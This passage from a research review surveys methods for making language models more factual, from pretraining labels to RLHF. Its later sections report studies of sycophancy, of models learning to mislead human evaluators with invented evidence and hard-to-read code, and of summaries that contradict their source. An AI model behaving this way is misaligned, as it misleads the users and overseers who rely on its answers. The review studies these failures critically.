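The hardest problem is that a model can judge sources only by how well they agree with the rest of its training text. In the experiments, the researchers made sure that the other text supported the truth. Web text usually does so on matters such as capital cities, and a model may learn to trust a site that gets those right, even on its page about a popular myth. But if most pages on a subject repeat the myth, the model can predict them better by trusting a site that repeats it than one that debunks it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead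 a model in this way about which sources to believe.

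## Can pretraining be changed to mark which sources to believe?

Developers usually know the web address of each page in their pretraining data, but normally leave it out of the text the model learns from. The model therefore has to infer the source from the page's style, vocabulary and any other clues in the text.

Starting each training page with its address would not by itself make a model prefer the truth. If the pages in the previous section's invented example were labeled this way, an ideal estimator would give the truth a probability of 95% after a careful site's address and 40% after a careless one's. It would predict both kinds of page better, but for a question with no address it would still give the truth the weighted average, 78.5%. A label can therefore help if a user supplies a good address with the question, or if the label changes what the model learns during training.

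### Putting the web address first

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the simplest version:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of its source, such as en.wikipedia.org. The cross-entropy loss covers only the document, so the model doesn't learn to predict the address.
2. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, so that the model also learns to work without them.

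The second stage is essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when the questions had no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary pretraining.

The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. Two other models, one trained on more data and one on text chosen by a quality classifier, provided a comparison. The table shows the average score and the results for MMLU, which covers many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions.

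| Training | Average of ten tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary, on selected text | 56.0% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, on 240 billion tokens | 56.7% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| With addresses | 56.7% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

Adding the addresses raised the average score as much as training on 50% more data. Gao and colleagues also found gains with two other collections of web text and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

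The evidence on factual accuracy is weaker. The MMLU score barely changed. The TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points, but chance could account for much of that because the test is small and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. More data or better text also raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points, so the gain may have little to do with marking sources. The largest improvement was on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the score rose from 46.0% to 51.2%.

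### Choosing an address for the answer

A user can also put a web address in front of a question. Gao and colleagues tried this, without giving worked examples, using the addresses of a trivia site and of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
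| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The trivia site's address raised scores on all four tests and the message board's lowered them, as we would expect if the model had learned what kind of text appears on each site. But the trivia site's address may have helped for reasons other than reliability, because it also signals that a question and its answer will follow. This helps a base model, which might otherwise continue the text in some other way. When the prompt already contained five worked examples, choosing a suitable address for each test raised the average by only half a point, to 57.2%.

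Many of the addresses in that second experiment were invented. One, www.factquizmaster.com, has no record of accuracy, so the model's only cue was the words in the name. A model that relies on site names would be easy to mislead, since anyone can register an address that sounds reliable.

### Why the labels help

Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every page from a site, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. Using only the last part of the address, such as "org", reduced it to 56.2%. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%.

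The random strings show that marking which pages belong together helps the model even without the site's name. The model could still be learning about reliability, because it can infer how good a source is from its pages, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with meaningless tags. The topic labels are harder to explain that way, because they helped almost as much, even though labelling a page as a biography gives the model little information about its accuracy. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model gives more weight to useful sources or simply organises what it learns better, without learning which groups are good.

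Later papers confirm that web addresses speed up training but disagree about other labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality scores and broad categories of topic and format made no noticeable difference, even though a quality score seems the most direct way to mark good text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels do help if they are fine-grained. Putting the label at the end of a document and training the model to predict it also helped. The results may therefore differ because some labels divide the text more finely than others, which fits the weak result for "org". *Beyond URLs* concludes that it is still unclear why such labels work.

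### Useful text among junk

A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea that a model learns more from good sources when it can recognise them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information each model had stored. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, in which each fact appeared 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared.

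The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When each useful fact appeared 300 times instead of 100, capacity was still three times lower. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and with 300 appearances it vanished. The models evidently learned that the token meant "useful", without being told, because the text after it repeated facts that were worth storing. Marking the junk instead also worked.

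Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich sites on their own. This is plausible, but their junk was text whose facts appeared too rarely to learn, not false text. Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. The models learned to favour repetition, so adding a website's address to its text might also help a model memorise false claims that the site keeps repeating.

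### Training a model to cite its sources

A label can also come out of the model with an answer, so that a reader can check where the answer came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a model of 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several invented people:

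1. They continued pretraining on the documents, giving each one an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames.
2. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions and then produce the identifier of the supporting document, using only half of the documents.
3. They tested it on questions about the other half.

The identifier's position mattered a lot. Putting it at the beginning of a document made the answers much worse. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely on seeing an identifier before recalling anything, much as Gao and colleagues' model did badly after always being trained with addresses. With a single identifier at the end, the model didn't learn to cite documents from the second half unless it also learned to recite the rest of the document first. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked best. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly,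 compared with 80.9% without identifiers, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of its correct answers.

Repeating the source identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also required several shuffled copies of each document. The model could not produce a made-up source, but only because the program restricted it to existing identifiers.

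Every fact in this experiment appeared in one document, and no two documents contained conflicting claims. The model therefore learned where it had encountered a claim, not whether to believe it. A person can still use a citation to judge whether to believe the claim. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources already known to be reliable.

### LawZero's proposal: "someone wrote X"

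Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build an AI system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. In a talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, described a "truthification pipeline" that would rewrite the training text so that every statement in it is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the theory. The method has three parts:

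1. The pipeline turns most text into records of who said what, where and when. A page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a statement that a certain society made this claim in 2025, which is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements have the factual form, "X is true". Even a claim in a scientific paper counts as something that somebody wrote.
2. The model learns to explain these records. When a record reports that someone wrote X, a component called the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one of the possible hidden causes. It can add others, such as the writer's motives. The model assigns a probability to each.
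3. A user asks for the probability that X is true, instead of asking what a person would write about X.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a claim deserves given a starting estimate and all the evidence. Suppose five websites assert a claim and one laboratory reports that it is false. The starting estimate is 50%, and the laboratory's report is 19 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If the websites would have made the claim whether or not it was true, they provide no evidence, and the claim's probability is 1/20, or 5%. A model that matches the text would still expect most websites to assert the claim.

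Suppose instead that the five websites investigated independently and each is right 80% of the time. Each one multiplies the odds by 4, so together they multiply them by 1,024. The odds that the claim is true are then 1,024 to 19, or a probability of 98%. The six statements are the same in both cases, so the hidden variable protects a model from a popular myth only if the model has correctly inferred why people repeat the myth.

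Bengio and colleagues state several assumptions on which the accuracy of such a system depends:

- With enough data, the best explanations of what people write will usually include facts about the world, because facts shape beliefs and a single fact can explain what many people say.
- The model will understand statements in the factual form as people intend them.
- Training will bring the model's estimates close to the Bayesian posterior on the questions that users ask.

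The second assumption is the most contentious. Outside mathematics and formal science, almost all the training text would have the form "someone wrote X", so a model might learn what "X is true" means for theorems and measurements but not for claims about history or diet.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the model practices the factual form on every subject, because explaining why someone wrote X requires estimating whether X is true. They also point out that both forms use the same words for the claim. They expect that giving those words a single meaning is the simplest way to account for paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and that a distorted meaning would fit this evidence less well.

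The practice helps only if the hidden variable stands for truth. It could instead come to mean "people like this believe X", which would explain much text. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a similar problem, since they tracked a property that matched the truth on some statements but not others. Measurements and proofs would rule out some wrong meanings, but few exist on subjects where myths are common. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift, and that tests could look for this. The paper suggests such tests, including checks that answers in the factual form stay the same under translation and that the model distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X".

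The 2026 paper's case is theoretical, and its premises still need to be tested by experiment. It specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Annotating text on a large scale is practical. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added machine-written comments to about 51 million pretraining documents, though to teach values rather than to mark reliable sources. Deciding which statements should get the factual form is harder, because a false statement marked as verified would count as strong evidence.

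Even if everything worked, the system's predictions would be honest but not always true. Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it depends only on the evidence and the starting estimate, and they accept that it may be wrong when the evidence is poor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

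### Training against common wrong answers

Another approach corrects particular facts regardless of source. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models learn common facts at the expense of rare ones. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to associate shoes with red and ignore the brand. It would then get the color of brand B's shoes wrong even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

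Their remedy needs a list of questions with known answers. For each category of question, they collect the wrong answers that the model most often considers likely. They then pair each correct answer with five of these and train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(change in right answer) − ln(change in wrong answer)])

Each change is the answer's new probability divided by its original one, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. For example, if the correct answer falls from 1% to 0.5% and the wrong one from 40% to 1%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct answers, which pushes their probability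 up.

They tested the method on PopQA, a set of questions that mostly concern obscure subjects:

| Base model | Before | Cross-entropy only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models less accurate, as the example would suggest. Combining it with cross-entropy worked better than cross-entropy alone, so making tempting wrong answers less likely seems to help a model learn the right ones. The comparison is less convincing for Llama, because cross-entropy alone nearly halved its accuracy, which training on correct answers should not do. The combined method raised the accuracy of a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, from 19.4% to 63.4%.

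These are the largest gains in factual accuracy from any method in this section, but they come from a much easier task. The training data was about 13,000 PopQA questions with their correct answers, repeated three times. If the test used the same questions, as the description suggests, the scores measure how well the models memorised the answers, not whether they became more accurate on other facts. The training also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%, though its MMLU score hardly changed.

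The name is also a little misleading, because Liu and colleagues continued training finished base models instead of changing pretraining from the start. They argue that base models can absorb new facts more easily than assistants, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B improved almost as much, from 10.7% to 33.2%.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Tested on | What improved | Evidence on factual accuracy |
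|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses (Gao and colleagues) | Web text, up to 8 billion parameters | Average test scores for a given amount of data | Small, uncertain gain on TruthfulQA |
| Marked useful text (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Invented biographies, small models | Number of facts stored | No false text in training |
| Document identifiers (Khalifa and colleagues) | Invented biographies, 1.1 billion parameters | Citing the right document | Better recall of facts in the documents |
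| "Someone wrote X" (Bengio and colleagues) | Theoretical argument | Not applicable | Depends on untested assumptions |
| DPO with cross-entropy (Liu and colleagues) | Known facts, up to 14 billion parameters | Accuracy on obscure questions | Large gains, probably on facts supplied in training |

Adding web addresses to the training text has the best evidence of any method at a realistic scale, and it takes almost no extra resources. But the experiments measured general performance and did not test what happens when reliable sites contradict more numerous unreliable ones. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same web text, one with addresses and one without, and ask both plain questions on which unreliable sites outnumber reliable ones. Researchers would also have to repeat the questions after post-training, because Gao and colleagues did not study how post-training interacts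 with the addresses.

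## Does training on human preferences make a model more factual?

Training a model to give responses people prefer makes it more factual when people can tell which answer is true. But people also like answers that are confident, agreeable and well argued, and false answers can have all of these qualities.

### How RLHF works

The best-known description of RLHF for language models is Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

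1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, many with such demonstrations, gave the starting model.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons of one response with another.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a single number, its reward, so that preferred responses got higher numbers.
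4. The starting model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores.

The reward model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's reward is higher by 1. The reward model's loss is again cross-entropy, applied to people's choices instead of tokens.

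Step 4 then maximises the average of

reward − β × ln(new probability of the response ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model. This makes the model less likely to produce odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives a true answer and a myth equally often, and raters prefer the true answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward model fits these preferences by scoring the true answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. A model that maximizes the objective then has its odds of giving the true answer multiplied by e^(0.405 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, and the model gives the true answer 98% of the time. Pretraining on text that was right 60% of the time would have led the model to give the true answer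 only 60% of the time. But if raters had preferred the myth in 60% of comparisons, the same preference training would have produced the myth 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves toward it. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

### Where truth can enter

Nothing in these formulas refers to the truth, so it can affect training only through the people who make the comparisons. Their choices depend partly on what developers ask them to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The researchers explained that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

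Raters also need to know the answer or be able to find it. Someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably mark down a response that denies it. Checking also takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced programmers ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. Two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63. The verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct and at 0.59 with whether it passed the two easiest tests, so a reward based on those two tests imitated human judgement better than a reward based on correctness.

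### InstructGPT's gains

Early results were encouraging. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The size of the gain on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, is less clear. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section, which relies on human judges, they call the improvement "small but significant". When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood.

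The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception. It did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though the contractors preferred its responses to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

These comparisons use GPT-3 before any post-training as the baseline, so part of the improvement may come from the demonstrations in step 1. The clearest gain was in invented content, probably because it is easier for raters to catch. They can check a summary's details against the text in the prompt, but they have to know or look up the truth about a popular myth.

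### Rewarding confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why RLHF makes models overconfident. They took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each response, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

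When asked to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions, models with only supervised fine-tuning used much of the scale, while versions trained with PPO or DPO gave ratings near the top. Accuracy on these tests generally rose with PPO, but the training made the models' stated confidence a poorer guide to which answers were correct.

Preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, so the experiment shows how reward models treat an unfamiliar label. They may treat assertive prose differently.

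Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence, so that good responses score better with high confidence and bad ones with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone, removes the confidence score before the response is marked, and then adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

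A response that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if it came with 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it came with 10%. These adjustments are reversed for a response that scores 1 below the average. Both remedies reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy. On school mathematics problems, for example, the first remedy cut a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO.

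Neither remedy requires a set of correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them. But both depend on the reward model scoring good answers above bad ones. If it scores a popular myth highly, they will train the language model to be confident about the myth.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also often went along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong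 poet, even when they could name the right one.

To see whether human preferences reward this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these differences to predict which response the person had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, so DeVilling's claim in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that the preferences behind RLHF do not encode truth at all is too strong. But other qualities also affected which response people preferred, and no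 single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 by generating many responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. When they repeated this after adding a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful responses, the chosen responses were more truthful. The reward model could evidently identify truthful responses better than it did in its ordinary scoring. Optimising more strongly for the ordinary scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

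### How much of it comes from preferences?

All five assistants had already had preference training, so testing them couldn't show which training stage was responsible. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after every stage. In the test that came closest to measuring factual accuracy, the models answered questions about mathematics and medicine, then faced up to four rebuttals, ranging from simple disagreement to an argument with a citation. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

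| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models gave in most often, and preference training made two of the three models give in less. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models echo users' opinions and whether they flatter people who ask for advice. On these two tests, sycophancy rose after pretraining, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

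This is good evidence that the preference stage is not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but human preferences may still contribute indirectly. If some of the supervised fine-tuning examples came from assistants trained on preferences, a model could learn sycophancy from those examples. Base models also need a different kind of prompt, which makes their scores less comparable with those of the other models.

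Human preference data also favors more agreeable responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that need correction. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from five countries.

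Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because people often favoured it when the user was right. When the user made a correct factual claim, people favoured agreement by more than 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. When the user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter, people favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment they favoured challenging the claim by 2.3 points. The preference evidently depends a good deal on who makes the comparisons and what they are asked to do. Even a weak preference may be unsafe, because reinforcement learning can make a model almost always do what only 60% of people preferred.

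Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that the data doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed. Changing the training can't remove every source of the problem. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 finished models.

### What changes inside the model

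Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that cause it to agree with a user's wrong answer. They used factual multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer. They tested attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They ran the model with and without the user's opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete recovery.

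One study found two groups of attention heads in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. Heads in the earlier layers carry the user's opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve the answer. When the user states a wrong opinion, it reaches the later heads before they retrieve the answer and biases them towards the wrong option. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points on questions with a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points on questions without an opinion.

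The base model already had both kinds of head. Post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged, with the ten strongest retrieval heads having an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the assistant. But it more than doubled the influence of what the user said, raising the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads from 0.051 to 0.116.

The comparison covers all of Llama's post-training, so the change may not come from training on preferences. It also uses only questions on which both versions gave in, so it measures how they give in, not how often. Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same base model, abandoned correct answers less often after post-training. Still, the Llama result suggests that a model can make a sycophantic error without having lost the fact.

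### Persuasion without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the model's responses to 250 questions per task. They had three minutes to check each answer against the story and ten minutes to check each program, which they could run.

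| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, human ratings of such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers had barely become more correct. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. It once supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers became more correct, and the wrong ones fooled people far less often.

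However, the experiment has a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that, in the experiment's code, the reward model never received the story. The model being trained received only the story's first few hundred tokens, which didn't contain the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model could only reward it for arguing plausibly.

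Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general human preferences, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two rows of the table.

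In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Many raters are in that position, so the experiment is informative about them, but it doesn't show that RLHF normally has this effect. The two experiments make a stronger case together than either does alone, because the same kind of reward, learned from general preferences, improved accuracy when the evidence was available and only persuasion when it wasn't.

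### Summaries that contradict their source

Preference training can also make a model misreport a document that it disagrees with. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim, such as health misinformation. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may add a separate disclaimer. They measured the difference in how often a model summarised the two kinds of document faithfully.

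| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning (percentage points) | Gap after DPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The errors also became harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the share of Tülu 3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Many of the documents made false claims, so such a summary may be true about the world, but it still misreports the document and would mislead a doctor or lawyer who needs to know what the document says.

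Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marks faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the worse response. Tülu 3's reward model provides mixed evidence. It still scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of safety-related pairs, but that is well below the 97.4% for subjective topics. A direct experiment provides stronger evidence. When they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Telling models to be faithful was less reliable and made five of fifteen worse.

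### When preference is a good stand-in for truth

Raters' preferences can serve as a proxy for truth when raters have the evidence and enough time to use it, and when the data doesn't reward some other quality more. Questions about a short text in the prompt meet these conditions fairly well, as do questions about facts that most raters already know. Questions about obscure dates usually don't, unless the developer pays someone to look them up, and neither do long arguments that a rater has only a minute to read. On popular myths, preference training may make a model less accurate, because it can turn the raters' majority belief into the model's only answer.

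Before training with a reward model, developers can check whether it favours true responses. They can take questions with known answers, write a true and a false response to each in the same style, and count how often the reward model scores the true one higher. They should then repeat the count with prompts in which the user says they believe the false answer. If the reward model usually scores the false response higher in those cases, training with it will tend to make the language model less accurate with such users.

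If raters miss an error in training because it is well argued, similar raters will probably miss it in the evaluation too, and the model will appear to have improved. Asking more people which model they prefer won't reveal this problem. Only a comparison with independently checked answers can show whether the model has become more factual.

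## Does post-training add knowledge or change which knowledge is expressed?

When a model answers more questions correctly after post-training, it may have learned new facts, or it may have become better at stating facts it stored during pretraining. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. But fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, and it can make the model worse at recalling facts it used to get right.

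Researchers can test the two explanations by asking a base model and its post-trained version for the same facts. If post-training mainly adds knowledge, the base model should fail on the new facts however the prompt is worded, and the gains should be limited to facts in the post-training data. If post-training mainly changes which knowledge is expressed, the base model should give the same facts with the right prompt, and training on one set of facts should improve answers about others.

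### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as storing a fact if, after reading the passage that led up to it, the model could either supply the missing name or date or answer a question about the fact. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

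GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but didn't directly know. The gap between storage and knowledge is partly a result of the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only after four. But it still leaves a lot of room for training to improve recall without adding facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case where a model's internal activity identifies the right answer perfectly, but the model is unlikely to write it even once in many attempts.

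Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed how training can make such facts available. Their main experiment used a small open model, Pythia-410M, and invented countries:

1. One copy of the model learned 1,000 capitals as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands.
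2. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in plain statements.

The table shows how often each copy completed a prompt with the correct new capital.

| Prompt | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

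Both copies had learned the new capitals, but only one could state them when the prompt ended in a colon. Training the statement-only copy on them for four times as long didn't help with the second prompt.

The first stage helped even when its facts were wrong. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in that stage with another country's capital, the model still got 68% of the new capitals right on the two prompts with colons, compared with 1% after training on statements only. With first-stage training on currencies, it got 94% right. The model was learning how to respond to a kind of request, and it could apply that skill to facts it learned later. A real base model has seen many more ways of asking than this one had, so post-training probably makes less difference to it.

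### When the base model recalls more

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that assistants recalled less than their base models, which is not what we would expect if post-training improved the expression of knowledge. They tested this in a competition that allowed no searching and no fine-tuning. Models had to give the areas of places, the seating capacities of venues, countries' neighbours, companies' stock exchanges, people's places of death and the winners of awards. The score rewarded complete lists, as well as empty answers when no answer existed, such as for the place of death of someone still alive.

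In one experiment, the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, saw a few completed examples and then continued an unfinished sentence, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". It generated at least 64 continuations per question, and the answers that recurred were kept. These answers scored 0.684. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 in chat, even with detailed instructions and a step for checking its answers. The base version did better on all six kinds of fact, by 0.203 for areas but only 0.012 for neighbouring countries.

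The chat format could have caused the difference, so Khalil and Mourad also gave instruction-tuned models the same unfinished sentences. The first three columns of figures show the share of a model's most frequent answers that were right, across 100 questions about areas. The last column shows how much the full competition score fell when they changed only the model's weights.

| Model | Base, unfinished sentence | Tuned, chat | Tuned, unfinished sentence | Loss in full score from tuned weights |
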